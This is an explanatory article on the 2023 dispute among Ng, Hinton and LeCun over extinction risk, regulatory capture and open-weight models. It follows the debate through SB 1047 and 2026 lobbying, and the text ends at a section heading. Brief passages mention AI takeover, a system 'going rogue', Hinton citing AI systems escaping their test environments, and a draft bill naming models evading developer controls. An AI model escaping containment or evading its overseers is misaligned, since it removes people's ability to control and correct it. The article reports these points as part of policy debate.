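# Geoffrey Hinton's reply to the Big Tech conspiracy claim and his dispute with Yann LeCun

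## What Ng, Hinton and LeCun said in October 2023

In late October 2023, several prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argued publicly about whether AI could wipe out humanity and who benefits from the fear that it could. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading this fear because they did not want to compete with developers who give their models away. Geoffrey Hinton, who had resigned from Google that spring, replied on X (formerly Twitter) that his resignation did not fit this account. Yann LeCun then told Hinton that he and fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio were unwittingly helping people who wanted to lock down AI research.

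The exchange consisted of one newspaper interview and a handful of posts, but the positions have lasted. In September 2026, Ng was still calling the extinction warnings science fiction and a publicity wave aimed at regulation (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

### The four researchers

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning means training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, and nearly all current AI depends on it. Journalists often call them the "godfathers of AI".

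Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, was a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto in October 2023 and no longer worked for a technology company. On 27 October he gave a lecture in Toronto about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, understand what they are doing, and about the existential risks of unchecked AI development, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

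Bengio was also an academic, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the head of Mila, a research institute there. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, he wrote in Canada's *Globe and Mail* a few days before the exchange that the major risks of AI were "keeping me up at night".

LeCun combined a chair at New York University with the post of chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for download that July, so LeCun's employer had a direct stake in any rule about giving models away. In September he had testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee in favour of the free exchange of scientific ideas, code and trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. (He left Meta in late 2025 and launched his own company, AMI Labs, as Capacity, a trade publication, reported.)

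Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and later became chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu. He also co-founded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which sell online courses. SiliconANGLE noted in *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) that Ng still taught at Stanford, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once studied under him. In October 2023 Ng also ran AI Fund, which starts and backs young AI companies.

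### The terms of the argument

In this dispute, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hinton and LeCun argue most about one form of it, AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

The dispute over regulation starts from a choice every developer of a large model has to make, which is whether to publish the model's parameters, or weights. These are the enormous set of numbers produced by training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A model with published weights is called open-weight, though in 2023 Ng, LeCun and most other people said "open source", a term borrowed from software. Once the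 weights are published, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies or stop users from training the safety restrictions out of them.

A licensing rule would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a large model. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, explained how strict AI rules in general could hurt small and open developers. Developers may decide not to share a model if the law holds them responsible for what strangers do with it. Established firms can absorb the up-front cost of compliance, but newcomers often cannot, so the rules protect established firms from competition. Prabhakar suggested writing exceptions for open models into the rules.

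Ng and LeCun both thought they were watching an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them and the rules end up serving those companies. A memo leaked in May 2023 made their suspicion somewhat more plausible. Its author, apparently a Google researcher, warned that open-source AI was "quietly eating our lunch" and OpenAI's too.

### The months before the exchange

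Extinction had become a political subject that same May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Business Insider noted in *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also signed, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. SiliconANGLE put the number of signatories at about 375.

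Neither Ng nor LeCun signed. Ng answered a week later in his newsletter with a letter under the title *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*

The signatories included people who ran companies that would be subject to any new rules and might gain from them, as well as university scientists with no such company.

By the end of October governments were starting to act. Hinton and Bengio, with 22 other academics and experts, had just proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. On Monday 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among many other things, it required developers of the very largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Ala Shaabana, a co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, which promotes open AI, complained to TechNewsWorld that companies would now need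 government approval to train a model. This overstated the order, which called for reports but created no licence.

The British government's AI safety summit followed on 1 and 2 November. LeCun attended the first day. He wrote in a post that he was not invited to the second, and that he was glad Nick Clegg of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral were there to defend open models. A collection of his writing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, includes the post.

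### Ng's interview

Over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of lobbying for regulatory capture. *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (Tech Newsday, 2023) covered the accusation. The *Australian Financial Review* published John Davidson's interview with Ng on Monday 30 October, the day of the executive order.

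Ng said some large technology companies would rather not face open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear" that AI could wipe out humanity. He said lobbyists were using that fear as "a weapon" to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community.

Ng objected to both the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" and the proposal to "impose burdensome licensing requirements". Together, he said, they produce the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI, which "would crush innovation". The case for licensing depends on the extinction risk, since a government that takes the risk seriously will accept a good deal of lost innovation to avoid it, but will otherwise find licences hard to justify. Ng did not oppose all regulation, and told the newspaper that he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

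Much of the coverage said Ng had accused the companies of lying, but the word is not in any of the sentences that Business Insider, VentureBeat and the game developer site 80 Level quote from him. Business Insider used it in its summary of the interview, VentureBeat put it in quotation marks as if it were Ng's, and 80 Level used it in a headline about tech giants. In the quoted sentences, Ng talks about companies "creating fear", which is an accusation about motive and leaves open what the people at the companies believe. He made much the same charge in a written statement for a US Senate forum, where he allowed that some of those who promote the fears are sincere.

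Ng also did not say whom he meant. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) supplied the names, listing Elon Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio as people who had "pushed this line". The article thus extended Ng's accusation against large technology companies to Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom worked for one.

### Hinton's post and LeCun's answer

Hinton replied on X no later than Tuesday 31 October. He restated Ng's view as the claim that the idea of extinction by AI "is a big-tech conspiracy", and answered, "A datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory is that I left Google". He wrote that he had left to speak freely about "the existential threat". He had given the same reason when he resigned in May, according to Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023).

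"Conspiracy" is Hinton's word. In the passages the press quotes, Ng does not use it or describe companies as acting together. Hinton also slightly changed Ng's claim, from companies creating fear of extinction to the idea of extinction itself being a conspiracy.

LeCun replied directly to Hinton in a post that Business Insider had reported by 1 November. He brought Yoshua Bengio into the exchange, writing that "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping those who want to put AI research" under lock and key. He said these people hoped to protect their business by "banning open research, open-source code, and open-access models". LeCun did not dispute Hinton's account of why he had left Google. He objected to the effect of what Hinton and Bengio said, though by writing "inadvertently" he accepted that they did not intend it.

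LeCun was less careful about the companies, at least at first. Responding to Ng's interview, he had written that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was releasing its models openly "and not lying about AI existential risk". He meant Meta, and a reader could easily infer that the others were lying. He then drew back, writing in a comment that VentureBeat reproduced, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used". Some technology leaders, he added, were "genuinely worried about existential risk". He thought these leaders were wrong and prone to exaggerate. He also thought a superiority complex led them to believe that they could be trusted with AI while the public could not, and that superhuman AI was just around the corner.

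Musk wrote that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", SiliconANGLE reported. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" and said that Big Tech was using it to promote its products and strengthen its position. Her view of the companies' motives was close to Ng's. But Ng and LeCun worried for open-source developers, while Whittaker and critics like her worried that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already happening, such as copyright theft and lost jobs.

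### What Ng did next

The press accounts of the exchange contain no direct reply from Ng to Hinton, but they do quote a sentence in which Ng said his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that overhyped risks such as human extinction would let lobbyists bring in "stifling regulations that suppress open-source and crush innovation". VentureBeat attributed the sentence to that week's issue of *The Batch*, Ng's newsletter. The letter that opens the issue, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, makes a similar argument but does not include the sentence, which comes from a post in which Ng advertised the issue. It survives because LeCun shared that post with a word of praise, as the collection of his posts on Hugging Face shows. The newsletter is dated 25 October, and LeCun shared Ng's post on 31 October, according to a listing for Ng (2023), *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly,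 Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*. Ng wrote the letter before Hinton's post appeared, so it cannot be a reply to it.

Hinton and LeCun kept arguing through November. LeCun asked whether Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source, and Hinton proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons too. Benzinga covered the exchange in *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. Later that month, according to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, they argued about how much weight LeCun should give to equally qualified experts who disagreed with him. Marcus wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that Ng "weighed in, too" on that later argument.

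The dispute does not seem to have ended the friendships. Ng posted a photograph of himself at a recent party for Hinton's retirement from Google. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with the caption "A reminder that people can disagree about important things but still be good friends." VentureBeat presented both pictures as coming after the quarrel, but LeCun probably posted his earlier. In the Hugging Face collection, which runs from newest to oldest, it appears below a post dated 23 October in an archive of LeCun (2023), a week before Ng's interview came out.

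## Does Hinton's departure from Google refute the conspiracy claim?

Hinton offered his resignation as a counterexample, but whether it works depends on what Ng was claiming. Ng may have meant that companies invented the fear of extinction and that the people who voice it do not sincerely hold it. A sincere scientist with no company behind him is a serious problem for that claim. Ng may instead have meant that some companies exploit or exaggerate a fear that others sincerely hold. Hinton's resignation does not refute this claim, which already assumes that some people are sincere.

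### What Ng was claiming

Ng came closest to the strong reading in the interview, since "creating fear" suggests that there was none before. He was milder in a letter in his newsletter, The Batch, on 25 October 2023, a few days before the interview appeared. He wrote that he had sought out people who worried about extinction and found their scenarios vague, but he did not doubt that many of them were sincere. Others, he wrote, had a financial incentive to spread fear: individuals could earn speaking fees, non-profits could raise funds, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. He did not include companies in this list, but in the next paragraph he wrote that their lobbyists were telling policy makers that AI is dangerous enough to need licences.

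Ng moved companies to the top of the list in his written statement to the Senate forum, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, which dates from shortly after Biden's executive order. He now described only "some" of the people promoting fear as sincere, where the newsletter had said "many". He said that large companies were interested in "hyping up fear" to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" and lock in their market, but companies can only hype a fear that already exists.

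A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, Ng tried to explain why people who know a lot about AI make what he considers extreme claims about it. He repeated the charge about regulation and added that some entrepreneurs use the danger to impress investors, by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also described a slower process in which someone gives a mild warning, gets attention or praise for it, gives a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent. A person who arrived at an alarming view this way could well believe it, so sincere and self-interested warnings are harder to separate than the two readings suggest. Ng ended by conceding that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess", and said he preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

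Ng's position had barely changed by spring 2026. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) wrote that he respected the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely concerned about extinction, but he accused big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block open-source competitors. He compared this to oil companies, which he said had worked for years "to create fear of nuclear energy". Many people feared nuclear power without any help from oil companies, so when Ng says companies create fear, he probably means that they add to fear that already exists.

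Judging by these texts, Ng holds the weak reading but tends to phrase it strongly. When Hinton used the word "conspiracy", he was answering something closer to the strong reading. That was a fair enough response to the interview people were discussing that week, but it didn't address the position Ng had set out in his own newsletter.

### Hinton's argument and the facts behind it

Hinton's post leaves most of the argument to the reader. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

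1. If the fear of extinction is a Big Tech conspiracy, then the people who voice it are doing so on behalf of big technology companies.
2. Hinton gave up a post at one of those companies and then voiced the fear.
3. So at least one leading voice does not fit.

The conclusion is modest, and "datapoint" describes it accurately. The first premise holds only on the strong reading of the conspiracy claim. If companies merely exploit a fear that others hold, their lobbyists can quote Hinton regardless of why he spoke.

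The second premise is mostly true, though a complication emerged later. Hinton had worked part-time at Google for a decade when he left in spring 2023, according to a CNN report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. He confirmed his departure on 1 May and denied that he had left to criticise the company. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was not a whistleblower, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him warmly.

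Hinton had also changed his mind about the risk of an AI takeover while he was at Google. In a 2021 commencement address, CNN recalled, he had called robots taking over "a very long way off" and said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. By the time he resigned, he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and MIT Sloan, the business school, reported that he now saw AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". This counts against the strong reading, because he told the public that takeover was remote while Google was paying him and became famous for the opposite view only after he left.

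After leaving Google, Hinton still had a tie to the industry through his investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). But Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, considers talk of extinction harmful. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he was still challenging doomsday predictions at a conference in September 2026. If the investment influenced Hinton at all, it gave him a reason to keep quiet about extinction risk.

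Hinton's reasons for leaving complicate the answer. In an interview with Zhao (2025), published by TMTPost as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he had always planned to retire at 75, was 75 when he left, and "was leaving Google anyway". He said he had not left "just to speak freely", but had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May.

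This differs somewhat from what he had written in October 2023, when the only reason he gave was to speak freely. It also makes his departure much less of a sacrifice. When someone leaves in mid-career to issue a warning, the sacrifice is evidence that the warning is sincere, but a person who was about to retire gives up very little.

The timing of Hinton's departure is still some evidence against the claim. He wanted to leave Google before he gave that interview because, as an employee, he would have had to consider how his words affected the company. He never said that Google had forbidden him to speak. But if Google had wanted the public to fear extinction, one of its most famous scientists would hardly have needed to wait until he retired to warn about it.

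The argument also doesn't rest on Hinton alone. Bengio, a university professor, had no post like Hinton's to give up and was saying much the same thing in 2023. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that former AI company researchers warned a New York City hearing the next month that humanity may lose control of AI. These people may well influence one another, so their warnings are not fully independent evidence. Still, the strong reading of the conspiracy claim has to explain all of them, and Hinton's retirement plans have no bearing on the others.

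### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show which claims the departure bears on. Suppose that before hearing about it, someone assigns a probability of 1/4 to the fear being manufactured (the strong reading), 1/2 to it being sincere and exploited by companies (the weak reading), and 1/4 to it being sincere and not exploited by companies.

They then estimate how likely a departure like Hinton's would be in each case. If the fear is manufactured, they put the probability at 0.02, because it would be odd for a senior scientist to start spreading it only after leaving a company. If the fear is sincere, they put it at 0.2, and they see no reason to change that figure if a lobbyist elsewhere is exploiting the fear. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the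 sum of these products, which here is 0.155.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of such a departure | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear manufactured | 25% | 0.02 | 0.005 | about 3% |
| Sincere fear, exploited | 50% | 0.2 | 0.100 | about 65% |
| Sincere fear, not exploited | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | about 32% |

The probability of the strong reading falls to almost zero. The weak reading rises from 50% to 65%, but only because it takes a share of what the strong reading lost. It is still twice as likely as its remaining rival, so Hinton's departure from Google is no evidence about whether companies are exploiting a sincere fear.

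The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much the retirement plan matters. If Hinton was leaving anyway, his departure is less surprising on the strong reading, so suppose its probability on that reading rises from 0.02 to 0.1. The departure then counts against the strong reading by a factor of two instead of ten, and the probability that the fear is manufactured falls from 25% to about 14%. This weakens Hinton's argument substantially, though the departure still supports it.

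A defender of the strong reading could raise the figure further by borrowing from Ng's list of incentives, since a retired scientist can also gain attention and speaking fees. But the more the explanation relies on Hinton's personal gain, the less it is an accusation against Big Tech.

None of this shows that the fear is correct. Ng and LeCun both think the people who hold it are sincere but wrong. In the Senate statement, Ng supported this view by estimating the risk that AI takes over and wipes out humanity within a century. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue with such a goal at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a risk of less than 1 in 10 million.

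Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that its assumptions were debatable, and the result depends almost entirely on them. Anyone who puts each step at 1 in 10 gets 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure. His estimate for the second step looks especially optimistic if the other leading systems share the fault that made the first one go rogue. But the calculation is at least an argument about the risk itself, and it would be no stronger or weaker if everyone who disagreed with Ng were paid to do so.

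Self-interest can also lead people to play down a risk. In *Bengio*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he called "motivated reasoning". There are also more jobs in building AI than in warning about its risks. If motives are a reason to discount warnings, they are also a reason to discount some of the reassurances.

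### What technology executives have said

Hinton's career is an indirect test of a claim about companies. In late 2024 the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely tested the claim more directly by gathering what technology executives had said about extinction. Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction served Big Tech, its leaders should be among the most vocal in spreading it.

Most leaders of the giant tech firms were not warning that AI threatened humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI matching human abilities across the board. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared how AI works to how a microwave oven works. Among current leaders of the giant firms, Lovely found only Musk saying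 outright that AI was an existential risk. The warnings came from the heads of the specialised AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and even some of these had softened. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In September 2024 he published an essay about the future of AI that did not mention extinction.

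This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence against Ng's claim, which accused companies that would rather not compete with open source. Meta gave its models away and Nvidia sold chips to everyone, so neither had much to gain from frightening people about open models. OpenAI and Google fit Ng's description best. They sold access to closed models, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement.

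A commenter on Lovely's article made the related objection that the survey left open whether some people had cynically exploited the fear. The commenter suggested that Altman might be one of them, since he could have talked up extinction to win support for OpenAI as a safety project, then played it down once safety became less profitable. But the commenter doubted that this was true of most people who worried. Lovely largely agreed and thought OpenAI had benefited most from the hype, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Both views are close to the weak reading, and any disagreement between them was about whether Altman had been sincere.

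The softening did not last. By 9 September 2026 OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the AI race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Altman also wanted American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing, although other technology leaders took the opposite side. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

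On 30 November the heads of the leading developers spoke out again within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists their proposals. Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help develop its successor, and government power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

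This history is hard to explain as simple cynicism. If Altman's warnings in 2015, his silence in 2024 and his warnings in 2026 were all sales pitches, then nothing he says or does could count against the accusation. Some of the 2026 warnings also came with sacrifices. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, which is a small sacrifice but an odd one for a company that does not believe its own warnings. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* points out, however, that the same leaders were racing to make the technology more powerful. That could be hypocrisy, but someone who thought the race was dangerous would also keep racing if they expected to lose it by stopping alone.

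The weak reading has new support. VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" on the familiar ground that small developers could not afford to comply. This objection would hold even if Amodei were sincere.

### Ng and Hinton at Ai4

In August 2026, Ng repeated his charge on a keynote panel with Hinton and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reported that Ng blamed prominent AI developers for much of the fearmongering and said their aim was to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Ng added that the companies now lobbying to keep AI closed were the same ones that had warned of extinction and mass unemployment.

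In Buntz's account, Hinton disputed the premise that companies want to be regulated and did not bring up his resignation this time. "All industries would like not to be regulated," he said, giving tobacco as an example. He said the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that development is the accelerator and regulation is the brakes. Hinton thought regulation was more like the steering wheel, and said that people like Musk and Zuckerberg could not be left to decide how it works.

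This is a better answer to Ng than the one from 2023 because it addresses what companies want rather than what one former employee believes. But it is too sweeping, since a company that fights rules that would bind it can still welcome rules that would hurt its rivals more. Even in the tobacco industry, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, while smaller competitors complained that the law would protect the company's lead.

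Hinton acknowledged the potential for fearmongering and the industry's complicated financial incentives, points that had made up much of Ng's argument since 2023. He also said, "I think there is a lot to worry about," and pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped the closed environments where their developers were testing them.

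## LeCun's charge that sincere warnings help companies restrict AI research

LeCun wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies, which granted that they were sincere. He objected to the effect of such warnings when they come from respected scientists. Hinton's resignation from Google is evidence about his motives, so it doesn't rebut this charge. LeCun was fairly generous even about the executives, since he had disowned the word "lying" and allowed that some of them were "genuinely worried", as VentureBeat reported.

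Good faith is no defence against a charge about effects, but LeCun does need to show that the warnings have the effects he describes.

### The post to Max Tegmark

LeCun had made the argument more fully two days earlier, on 29 October 2023. *Regulate Us!*, a thread on the Scanalyst forum, reproduces the text. He wrote that "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and accused them of attempting regulatory capture. He added, "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

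LeCun was answering Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who had helped to organise an open letter that March calling for a pause in AI development. Tegmark's message, which DailyAI reproduces, said that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio and others "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few* reported that LeCun was addressing Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but the post names all three in addition to "you". LeCun used the phrase "are the ones" because Tegmark had brought up corporate lobbying in a message to a Meta executive, and LeCun was replying that other companies were doing it.

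Hassabis told the broadcaster CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture.

LeCun's posts to Tegmark and Hinton contain an argument with four premises:

1. Some companies want rules that would burden open models.
2. Warnings from respected scientists make such rules more likely.
3. The rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.
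4. That outcome would be worse than the danger the rules address.

According to DailyAI, LeCun wrote on 1 November that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driver assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels".

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance behind some states' bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please both by repeating the Baptists' reasons in public.

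In LeCun's version, Hinton and Bengio are the Baptists. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, made the same point in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. He said "AI doomers could be unintentionally aiding big tech firms" by pushing for rules that only the biggest companies could afford to follow.

The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drink. Similarly, LeCun's first three premises are about companies, lawmakers and markets, not how AI systems will behave, so all three could be true and Hinton's warnings still correct. Some people hold both views. Fortune (2023) quoted the investor Elad Gil, who considered AI an existential risk over the coming decades but opposed regulating it for now, partly because he thought regulation would favour the big established companies.

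A Baptist who found out about the bootleggers could also keep opposing alcohol and ask for a better law. If LeCun's first three premises are true, they are a much stronger reason for Hinton to be careful about which rules he backs than for him to stop warning people.

People can also test Yandle's account by watching what companies do when a rule based on the warnings comes before lawmakers. If the account is right, the companies that stand to gain from the rule will support it, or at least not fight it.

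### What happened to SB 1047

The best test of LeCun's charge so far is California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024. In its final form, the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, but developers would not have needed a licence.

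Hinton endorsed the bill. In a joint letter with Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, he called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it, consistent with his post about computation limits. He argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for how other people used those models.

Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill too. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, also supported the bill. The legislature passed it in late August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a model's size and cost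 are poor indicators of how dangerous it is.

LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to get regulation. But when Hinton endorsed proposed regulation, OpenAI and Google fought it and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support. This is strong evidence against a simple version of LeCun's first premise, that the companies want strict rules because small rivals can't afford to comply with them.

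A defender of LeCun could reply that SB 1047 did not suit the companies' purposes because it would have exposed them to lawsuits, whereas a federal licence might have protected them. Altman had proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, although he said it should exempt smaller companies and open models below a certain level of capability. The reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it must accept that scientists' warnings can also support rules that the companies dislike. In 2024, Wiener's supporters used Hinton's warnings against OpenAI and Google.

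The vote offers some support for LeCun's second premise. The bill's sponsor and its scientific supporters justified it by citing catastrophic risk, and a majority of legislators voted for it. It is hard to tell how much the scientists influenced the vote, and they did not persuade the governor.

### The lobbying of 2026

In July 2026, technology companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry real risks but argued that prohibition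 was the wrong response. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

The signatures of Google and OpenAI are weak evidence of enthusiasm. Masnick (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that both companies signed days late, after people noticed they were missing. Still, a company trying to get open models banned would be unlikely to sign at all.

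Anthropic did not sign, so it is now the company that best fits LeCun's first premise. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. He replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he asked for mandatory safety testing of all models before release, export controls on chips, and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). Masnick wrote in a headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes [open models] good".

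That is an exaggeration, but the same rules can be harder for some developers to meet than for others. The developer of a closed model can pass a test by adding safeguards on its own servers and improve them later, while the developer of an open model has to build them into weights that anyone can alter. Amodei's proposals would therefore probably burden open models more, even if he has no wish to harm them, and that is enough for LeCun's first premise.

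In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and this time critics complained that the company wanted too little regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but AI companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

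Safety advocates were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. Business interests seemed to Hashim to have won out over safety concerns. Anthropic said the draft contained proposals it had been making to lawmakers since June. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company later promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

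If Hashim is right, this is regulatory capture, but it differs from the kind LeCun described in 2023. He expected companies to use the scientists' warnings to win harsh rules that would crush open competitors. Here a company that agrees with the warnings drafted a mild rule that would suit itself, so in Yandle's terms the bootleggers would be weakening the law the Baptists wanted.

The ban on Chinese open-weight models that US officials were reportedly considering in July seems to have had little to do with fear of extinction. Masnick described the case for it as a mixture of national security and anti-China propaganda, much like the earlier case for banning the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. LeCun's second premise may still be true, since warnings from scientists can make restrictions more likely even if they are not the only cause. But rivalry with China now gives lawmakers a reason to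 restrict some open models, and they would have that reason even if Hinton and Bengio had never issued their warnings.

### Whether the rules would leave AI to a few companies

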